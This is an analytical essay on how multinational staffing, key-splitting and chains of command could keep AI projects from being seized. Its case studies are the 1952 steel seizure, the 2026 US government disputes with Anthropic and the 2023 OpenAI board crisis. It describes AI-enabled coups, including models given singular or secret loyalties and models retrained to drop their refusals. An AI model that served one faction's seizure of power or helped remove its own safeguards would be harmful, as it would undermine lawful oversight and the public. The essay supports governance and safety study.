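# Multinational staffing and national chains of command as barriers to seizing an AI project

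## Who could seize an AI project, and whose help they would need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and the leading ones are American. They produce sets of numbers called model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a person could steal or commandeer an AGI project. Seizing a project means taking control of its models or computing power, either without lawful authority or by abusing such authority, to gain power over others.

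A national project, whether a company or a state body, operates under the law and government of one country. Several governments would own and oversee a multinational project. One argument for a multinational project is that it would be harder to seize, because a would-be dictator would need help from people who answer to foreign governments, and some of them would refuse. The strength of that argument depends on who attempts the seizure and whose help they need.

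### The three possible seizers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger. Any of them would need a model's weights, the computing power to run it and a way to make it obey. The weights are a file, and one copy is enough. Computing power is harder to get, because the danger comes from running millions of copies of a model at once, which takes large data centres. Developers train their models to refuse many harmful requests, so whoever seizes the project also needs either a version without those refusals, which some lab employees use in their work, or the staff and computers to retrain the model.

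A head of government starts with legal authority, police and an army, but lacks the model's weights and the skill to use them. He can demand access on grounds of national security. MacAskill and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that a government could also take over a company by force if the company became extremely powerful. He would still need people to unlock the weights, run the data centre and retrain the model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson calls this kind of attempt an "executive coup", in which a person already in office removes the courts' and the legislature's checks one after another, as happened in Venezuela.

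A military faction has weapons and disciplined people but no legal right to give a lab orders. It can occupy a data centre, though it then faces the same shortage of engineers and the risk that other units will drive it out.

The lab's own leaders have the weights, the computers and the staff, but they lack force. They may be able to demand unmonitored access for themselves. In MacAskill and Hadshar's account, a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or, once AGI exists, simply ignore it. But the leaders' government has far more force than they do and can watch what they do. Precedents for a corporate coup are scarce. Davidson mentions the American fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic", but knows of no arms manufacturer that turned its own aircraft on its government. He explains that the manufacturer would need soldiers to use the weapons, and that the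 army trains those soldiers and they are committed to the rule of law. He adds that the army buys from several firms, which would all have to collude.

### Why seizing power has needed many people

Both of Davidson's reasons concern people whose cooperation would be needed. The philosopher David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that force is always on the side of the governed because they outnumber their rulers, who therefore have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

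A coup can still succeed with few willing helpers if most other people do not act against it. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions, provided that the rest of the army did not intervene. On AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why soldiers stay out. They do not want to fight one another, so most of them wait to see who is winning. The plotters take the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, and the lack of any objection seems to confirm it. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest cannot find out that they all disapprove. Governing afterwards requires wider support. In one case in Ghana, Davidson says, discontent spread so widely after a military coup that the officers handed power back.

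An engineer whose approval the software requires can stop plotters from seizing an AI project by staying at home, whereas a soldier who stays in barracks during a coup makes things easier for the plotters. The engineer's absence remains a barrier for as long as the project needs the engineer.

*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the need for other people's help may disappear. Even dictators rely on soldiers to apply force, officials to carry out policy and a workforce to keep the economy going. If AI systems surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and administration, and can control robots that replace soldiers, a leader could replace all these people with machines. Developers could build the machines to obey one person, either openly (a singular loyalty) or in secret (a secret loyalty). AI would also replace people inside the lab. Researchers need access to the strongest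 models to do their work, but once AI does the research, a handful of executives may be the only people with access, and the colleagues who might have noticed and reported a plot will be gone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has expressed a similar worry that autonomous weapons leave too few "fingers on the button", as The Decoder reported in January 2026.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar largely accept that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same AI capabilities, since others could use their AI to stop the plotters. Much of their case therefore depends on a few people getting exclusive access to systems well ahead of everyone else's. They expect rising training costs, faster progress once AI does AI research, and government centralisation to make this more likely. Their other route, machines loyal to one leader throughout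 the army and the civil service, doesn't require exclusive access, but those institutions would first have to hand over a great deal of work to AI. The army would not have to automate completely, though, because a few battalions have been enough to seize power in the past.

Anthropic makes much the same argument in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have always required, and to refuse its help even when Anthropic asks. If that works, it restores some of the lost check. But Anthropic also trains Claude, and a leader with full control of the training could presumably produce a model that wouldn't refuse. Preventing that would still require people whose permissions let them stop it.

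### The smallest colluding group

A project's smallest colluding group is the fewest people or governments who could seize it together without anyone else's help. The size of this group is a useful measure of how hard the project is to seize.

A lab might divide its controls among three people. The head of security can release the weights from storage, the head of computing can assign the data centre's machines, and the head of training can approve a run that changes whom the model obeys. A seizure needs all three steps, so the smallest colluding group is three. If the head of security stands in for the head of computing during holidays, it falls to two. If a system administrator can edit the list of permissions, it falls to one, whatever the organisation chart looks like, because the measure counts only the people needed for the easiest route.

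The chief executive in this lab holds none of the three permissions, but she may still be able to replace anyone who refuses with someone who will cooperate. The seizure would then take as many people as before, but she could choose them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar address this sort of problem when they write that security measures must hold against even the most senior insiders. They suggest, among other measures, requiring several people to approve access to models without guardrails, and separating duties so that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI could do all of the work.

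Counting the people whose help is needed also misses what may be called correlated loyalty, the tendency of people who share a superior, a nation or a culture to give way together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three department heads has a 0.2 probability of obeying an improper order. If they decide independently, the probability that all three obey is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If they always decide alike, because they trust the same boss or fear the same police, it is 0.2, the same as if only one person's help were needed. This is the best reason to care about the nationality of staff, since people with different superiors in different countries ought to be less likely to give way at the same time.

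A related concept in political science is the winning coalition, which Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* as the minimal set of people whose support an incumbent needs to remain in power. They argue that leaders put more weight on effective public policy when this set is larger. The smallest colluding group is a narrower concept because it includes only the people who must act for a seizure to succeed, not those whom the new ruler must keep content afterwards. A dictator might need three engineers to seize power and thousands of officials to keep it the following year, unless AI has taken over the officials' work.

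### Four meanings of "multinational staffing"

A project can have a multinational staff in at least four ways, which differ in what happens to someone who refuses an order.

The most familiar arrangement is a national lab that employs foreign citizens. A French engineer at a Californian company works under American law and a contract with that company. If she refuses an order, her manager can dismiss her, and the French government has no formal say, though it does have some leverage. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) lists a ban on citizens working on AI projects in the United States among the threats other countries could make. Such a ban would take away many of the lab's staff at once, but it would not let the French government block one particular step, and the lab could carry on with whoever stayed.

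A joint body can also hire international staff directly, as the United Nations does. These employees owe their duty to the organisation, and the UN Charter forbids the secretariat's staff to take instructions from any government. Their different backgrounds may somewhat weaken correlated loyalty. But the head of the body needs no government's permission to replace an employee who refuses an order.

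Seconded staff are people whom a government lends to the joint body and can recall. Their careers continue at home, so an official who refuses an improper order can hope for protection there. Her government can also instruct her to refuse. Its power to recall her is close to a veto if the work cannot go on without her, but if a colleague can quickly replace her, recalling her is only a protest.

The remaining arrangement gives each country's team a key, a piece of code or a physical control without which the model will not run. MacAskill's proposal includes a version of this, in which the founding members each hold part of the encrypted weights. If the system needs every key, any one team can stop the model from running by refusing to use its own. The police of the host state, the country where the project's staff or computers are, can arrest a seconded engineer who lives there, but they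 cannot seize a key that another government keeps at home.

Only secondment and national keys tie a person's refusal to another government. In the other two arrangements, a foreign employee who refuses does so alone, however many nationalities are on the staff. The drawback of the tie is that a team that takes orders from one government will tend to act together. If that government joins the plot, most of the team will probably go along, so twenty people on it count as closer to one member of the colluding group than to twenty.

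### One shared project or several rivals

Researchers disagree about whether a shared project would be safer from seizure. MacAskill tentatively thinks it would be. He expects the member countries of a democratic coalition to demand checks and balances, because each will fear that the others could disempower it. He also argues that, because few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders had an independent one-in-ten chance of wanting to become a dictator, the chance that a majority would want to is less than one in a thousand. That figure depends on independence, and allied countries can drift in the same direction at the same time.

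In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar raise the opposing worry that having a single project at all could make a seizure easier. Rival labs have both the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice, and merging them would remove that safeguard. A project without competitors also has less reason to sell its best systems, so a few insiders could more easily keep them to themselves. Planting a secret loyalty in those systems would probably be easier too, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find it. And a single American project would be closer to the government than several companies could be, because one president would have to deal with all of those companies. Planners could build checks and balances into the project, but these would be policies, which are easier to reverse than competition. Davidson and Hadshar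 ask what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had become very powerful. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralisation would do more harm than good. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. MacAskill's argument about mutual fear works best against a project run by one government. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also argue against that option in *The Manhattan Trap*, on the grounds that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over their own country, making a successful coup far more likely. Davidson and Hadshar compare one project with several. A multinational project could well be harder to seize than a national monopoly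 but also more dangerous than a handful of well-regulated competitors. MacAskill himself lists concentration of power as a drawback of such a project compared with regulated private companies, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends avoiding unnecessary centralisation and, if it happens anyway, oversight by allied nations.

No multinational AGI project exists, so nobody can settle the matter by studying one. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture to work on frontier models, with initial funding of over €1 billion. European countries agreed in December 2026 to set it up, and it is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Seven countries are taking part in the lab, a non-profit that combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over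 five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Other governments have focused on supervision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

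The evidence is therefore by analogy. Scholars who ask how to design a joint project often turn to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for the model of Intelsat, the organisation that several governments founded to own a global satellite system. Cases in which someone gave an order and other people had to decide whether to carry it out are more relevant to the narrower question of seizure. These cases involve presidents and companies, officers with nuclear weapons in their care, and allied crews whose governments disagreed. All of them differ from an AI project in important ways. A stolen warhead is missing from its owner's stock, but a set of weights can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place. The generals in these cases also could not replace a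 reluctant crew with software.

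## A president against private companies: the steel mills in 1952 and Anthropic in 2026

The head of government has the most direct legal route to seizing a national project, because the lab's owners and employees are subject to laws that his officials enforce. Two American cases show how far a president can go. Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 and held them until the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. In 2026, Donald Trump's administration tried to dictate the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models, and a few months later it made the company withdraw its two most advanced models.

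### The steel mills

After months of failed talks over a new contract, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. The United States was fighting in Korea, and Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. The order appears in full in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court judgment that ended the seizure. It let Sawyer set the workers' terms of employment but left the existing managers to run the companies and handle their money. Sawyer called on the president of each company to serve as its operating manager for the government.

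The seizure required very few people to do anything unusual. Truman signed an order, Sawyer passed it on, and the company presidents obeyed "under protest". The union called off its strike, and its members went on making steel for the same managers. The workers had little reason to object, since Sawyer might give them the pay rise the companies had refused.

The companies resisted only in court. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. In the district court, the government's lawyer claimed that the president had inherent power to seize the mills without any statute. Judge David Pine "shocked the nation" by rejecting the claim, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 30 April, Pine ordered Sawyer to give up the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day.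 The Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May and ruled against Truman, six to three, on 2 June. The government returned the mills, the workers walked out, and the strike lasted until late July.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes allowed the government to seize property, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose seizure procedure the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also voted against letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes.

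A president who took over an AI lab without a statute would face this precedent, but it leaves some room for argument. Louis Fisher's encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that only two of the six justices in the majority, Black and William Douglas, insisted on specific authority for a seizure. The other four took different views of what a president may do in an emergency.

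### What 55 days would mean for a lab

The Supreme Court could undo the steel seizure because Sawyer still had the mills and could give them back. A seizure of model weights would be harder to undo. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. If a lab obeyed under protest and sued the next morning, as the steel companies did, the government might have its copy before a judge had read the complaint. A later ruling could order officials to delete the file, but nobody outside the government could easily check that they had deleted every copy.

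The remaining 54 days would give the president time to have the model's refusals removed. That takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, so several weeks is probably enough if skilled people are willing to do it. A court could still make the government return a seized data centre, but it couldn't do much about work already finished there.

Staff at an AI company are more likely to resist a seizure than the steel comparison suggests. The steel companies' managers and workers only had to keep doing their usual jobs, whereas a president seizing an AI project would be asking engineers to break their employer's security rules and build a model that obeys him, and some would refuse. The steel case is better evidence of how executives would respond, because their lawyers will usually advise them to obey first and sue afterwards.

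### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's leaders refused a government demand in February 2026. This account comes mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

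On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Dario Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

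Hegseth then chose to exclude Anthropic rather than invoke the Defense Production Act. On the afternoon of the 27th, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Both men still wanted the military to keep using Claude during a transition of up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

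Officials across the government moved quickly. The agency that runs federal purchasing suspended Anthropic's models that day, and the personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Other agencies did nothing or took only interim measures. The statute behind the designation gave Hegseth no power over other agencies' purchases or contractors' unrelated business, so many of the officials who did act were relying on little more than a social media post.

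The courts took much longer. Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 26 March, but the appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other statute (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026). The appeals court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 27 August, six months after Trump's post, Lin gave final judgment that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic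 asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

The government lost under one law but kept much of what it wanted under another. Youngstown looks unusually fast and decisive by comparison, even though the country was at war then too.

According to the California record, once Anthropic has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. This matters more for a seizure than the rulings do. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, so if officers had ignored them, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop them and might not have found out. A president in that position can already use a powerful model. He doesn't need the lab's consent until he wants a newer one, which Anthropic has to train separately and deliver as a replacement.

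A model can still refuse requests because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But a lab that deliberately trains its model to refuse may be penalised for it. In the September decision, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing authorised national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

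Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because he had other suppliers. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work around the height of the dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity. Davidson and Hadshar argued for having several AI projects on the grounds that rivals watch one another. This monitoring works best against a lab's own leaders. A president who faces several capable labs needs only one of them to agree, which lowers the minimum number of people who must collude.

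### The export-control letter

The administration's next move against Anthropic was a letter, received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had shown the government a way round Fable's safeguards, which it considered a minor bypass. It said it disagreed with the order but complied. A licensing system for AI models took shape after the letter. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the system as "de facto" and run under a framework that the Trump administration has not made public.

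Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, and his department needed nobody else's approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

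The legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces it to a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Lutnick treated the model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that advice was still on its website. Officials often send private letters of this kind about chips bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

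An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the letter in court, but the dispute ended by negotiation. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted organisations from the controls on Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The models had been offline for 19 days. In 1952 Judge Pine took 22 days to issue the first ruling against the steel seizure, and people at the time thought him bold.

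At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, without waiting for a letter of its own. It held back the general launch until the administration approved it in July. Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the treatment of Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. He points out that Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any power to require licences.

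### Stopping a model and taking one over

Lutnick ordered a company to stop providing a product, whereas Truman ordered steel companies to hand over control of their mills. A president seizing an AI project would likewise have to take control of the weights, the computers and the staff's work. American law gives officials several powers they could use against a lab, but most are better suited to stopping it than to taking it over.

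| Lever | What it lets officials do | Who has to act | Use against Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Stop foreigners from receiving or using a model | Commerce secretary, then the lab staff who manage access | Used in June |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Stop the military and its contractors from using a model in sensitive systems | Defense secretary, then purchasing officials and contractors | Used from February |
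| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest | President, then Treasury officials and banks | No reported use |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them first | President or a cabinet secretary, then the lab's executives and engineers | Threatened in February |
| Seizure clause in the military draft law | Take over a plant that refuses certain military orders | President, then the officials who take over and the plant's staff | No reported use |

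The emergency powers act requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it to cut a lab off from foreign investors or customers, but it gives him no general right to take an American company's property. Congress let the Defense Production Act's seizure powers lapse in 1953. Hegseth had in mind the act's surviving power to put defence orders ahead of others. Defying such an order is a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. It is also unclear whether the government could use the act to demand something a company doesn't make, such as a Claude retrained to refuse nothing. The draft law comes closest to what Truman did, but it refers to "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and no court has decided whether model weights are either.

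The events of 2026 show that stopping a model is easy. One cabinet secretary signed a letter, Anthropic's leaders accepted it within hours, and a few engineers switched the models off. None of them had a strong reason to refuse, because an engineer who worries about AI misuse can turn a model off with a clear conscience, and the company expects to turn it back on later.

These events don't show that taking over an AI lab is easy, because nobody tried to do it. A president can order a nuclear strike on his own authority, but he can't copy a model's weights without access to them. He needs lab staff to unlock the weights and retrain the model, a cabinet secretary to issue the order, government lawyers to defend it, and either the lab's chief executive or someone who will act without the chief executive's approval. The computers often belong to a cloud company, so he may also need that company's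 executives and technicians.

The president can dismiss officials who refuse but not the lab's engineers, though he can threaten the engineers with prosecution or send federal agents to take the storage devices. If the lab has encrypted the weights, the agents will also need whoever holds the keys. In a lab with loose controls, a seizure could require as few as five or six people, and the physical obstacles are small when the data centres are in the president's own country.

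A president could also act indirectly, by using his power to stop a lab's business until its leaders agree to hand something over. Anthropic told the courts that the February measures could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, and it still would not accept the Pentagon's terms. But in June it had to negotiate to get its models back, and DW reported that it would cooperate with the government on a protocol for AI. A company with less money or fewer principles might have given up more. Stopping a lab's business may be a more realistic threat than seizing the lab, since it is easier and the president can wait for the chief executive to give in.

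### The government's hold on foreign employees

Foreign staff do little to prevent the seizure of an AI project in a national lab, because the host state can remove them. American export rules have long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter extended this idea to using a model. As a result, from 12 June Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully work with their company's most advanced systems, and their home governments had no part in the decision.

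Visas give the government more leverage. Many foreign researchers work on the H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship. A researcher who loses her job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, and he let the homeland security secretary waive it for individual companies. An administration could therefore grant or deny waivers depending on whether a lab cooperates. Most foreigners cannot do classified work anyway, since they cannot ordinarily hold an American security clearance. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a company clearance to support Top Secret projects, and the government can also revoke that clearance.

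Suppose the head of training in the three-permission lab described earlier is a French citizen on a work visa. A president who expects her to refuse can have the commerce secretary send the lab a letter. She loses access that evening, and the company, which has to keep operating, transfers her permission to an American colleague. Nobody asks her to do anything improper. The three people who hold the controls now all answer to the same police and courts, which makes correlated loyalty more likely.

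Removing every foreigner would deprive the president of much expertise. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with top papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those who worked at American institutions, about 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States, so roughly six in ten had come from abroad. These figures are several years old and include universities as well as companies. They also overstate how many people a letter like Lutnick's would reach, because many have since become citizens or permanent residents, who generally count as Americans under export rules. Even so, a lab that lost all its remaining foreign staff would slow down, and outsiders would notice. Lutnick's letter was private, but Anthropic announced it publicly within hours.

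The same rules would apply to a multinational project with its computers in the United States, unless a treaty or a new statute exempted it. Staff on loan from Paris or Tokyo would be foreigners under American export law, and sending their governments a copy of the weights would be an export. Conner leaves open whether the administration's unpublished framework already prevents American labs from sharing models with other governments.

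## A company leader against the board: OpenAI in November 2023

A lab's chief executive already controls the weights, computers and staff that a president would have to obtain. The company's directors are best placed to stop her from misusing them, because they can dismiss her. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and less than five days later they agreed to take him back. Altman wanted his job back and was not trying to seize anything. He and his supporters relied on bargaining, public pressure and the threat to resign, all of which were lawful. But the directors lost even though they had all the formal power they needed.

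### The dismissal and the return

OpenAI was then a non-profit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary had no votes, and Microsoft had no seat on the board despite having committed about $13 billion. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four of them could remove the chief executive.

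Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman on a Friday. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers. Microsoft's executives learned of the firing only minutes before the public did. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but within two days she was working to bring Altman back. Late on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

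On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The directors gave in late on Tuesday. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and two new directors replaced the other three who had voted against Altman.

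Altman made concessions too. He went without a board seat until March 2024 and accepted an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal.

More of the directors' reasons came out later. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. In a 52-page memo to the outside directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Murati. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026).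 The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May.

So the employees took sides without seeing the board's main evidence. Perhaps fewer would have signed if the directors had published the memo. According to news reports at the time, even Shear, whom the directors had just hired, threatened to leave unless they could justify the dismissal.

### Why the directors gave in

The directors could fire Altman, but they could not train or run models themselves. If the staff had left, the board would have kept the weights but had almost nobody to use them. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology and owned the computers it ran on, so the employees could have continued their work there under Altman. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. A collapse would have moved most of the work to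 Microsoft, where the directors had no authority.

The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Many held shares in OpenAI's profits and were about to sell some in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Shares can also discourage people from speaking up. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and the company dropped the rule.

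Some employees later told Business Insider that colleagues had pressed them to sign, so not every signature showed loyalty to Altman. The letter had about 500 names when it first appeared, and as the count rose, everyone else could see who was winning. An employee who doubted Altman but expected everyone else to leave had little reason to stay. Naunihal Singh gives a similar explanation of why soldiers join a coup, or at least don't resist it.

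Staff do sometimes turn against their leaders. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, because they objected to the work itself, and Google let the contract lapse. OpenAI's staff had no such objection. They signed a letter supporting a popular boss, which asks much less of people than helping him break the law, so the letter is poor evidence that 700 people would have joined a seizure.

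The episode is better evidence about what happens before a leader tries to seize a project. Directors who suspect their chief executive will usually have to act on ambiguous signs, such as missing information or complaints from a few colleagues, while most of the staff see nothing wrong. A leader who survives an attempt to remove her will probably face a friendlier board, and her critics may not stay. Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and Murati in September. If the leader later tried to seize the company's models, fewer of the people who had doubted her would be there to object.

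### An international staff on one side

OpenAI recruited from all over the world. Murati comes from Albania, and Sutskever grew up in Israel and Canada. The three researchers who resigned on the first night, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry, are all Polish.

Nobody seems to have published the signatures by nationality, but so few employees declined to sign that foreign and American staff cannot have taken opposite sides. Suppose that 30 per cent of the staff, or 231 people, were foreign citizens. At most 70 employees did not sign. Even if all 70 were foreign, 161 of the 231 foreign employees, or 70 per cent, signed.

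The staff's loyalties were highly correlated in the sense used earlier, and their different nationalities did little to change that. An engineer from Warsaw had the same employer, boss and kind of shares as one from Ohio. Her government had not sent her to OpenAI, had no instructions for her and would not have found her another job if she had defied her colleagues. If she was on an H-1B visa, she also had a practical reason to go along with them, because she would soon have needed a new sponsor if OpenAI collapsed, and Microsoft was offering to hire everyone.

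The quarrel also had nothing to do with any country's interests. Foreign employees might well have behaved differently if Altman had proposed to give the American government exclusive use of the models. The letter shows only that nationality does not divide a workforce when the dispute is unrelated to it. A chief executive who wanted power for herself would try to keep national interests out of the dispute.

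### Whom a leader would have to win over at Anthropic

OpenAI's board was an unusual attempt to put people with no duty to investors in charge of a company that depends on investors. Fortune counts only three companies that have given such people power over investors. Anthropic is the one that went public most recently, in November 2026. Its rules appear in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing American companies make before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has five classes of share, and most of the power comes from two single shares that carry no claim on profits.

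| Class | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | The other 49.9 per cent |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
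| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and the trustees choose their own successors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October. The four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

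Suppose that a chief executive who is also a co-founder learns that the directors want to dismiss her, and that directors, founders and trustees all decide by simple majority. She needs to keep four of the seven directors from voting against her. Three of them depend on the founders' share, which she controls if three of the other six founders agree with her, though Lichtenberg notes that the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders if most of the founders can't agree. She also needs one of the trust's four directors, and two of the four trustees to block the trust from replacing that director. That makes seven people, including her, or eight if one of the founder-elected directors is not a founder and also needs persuading.

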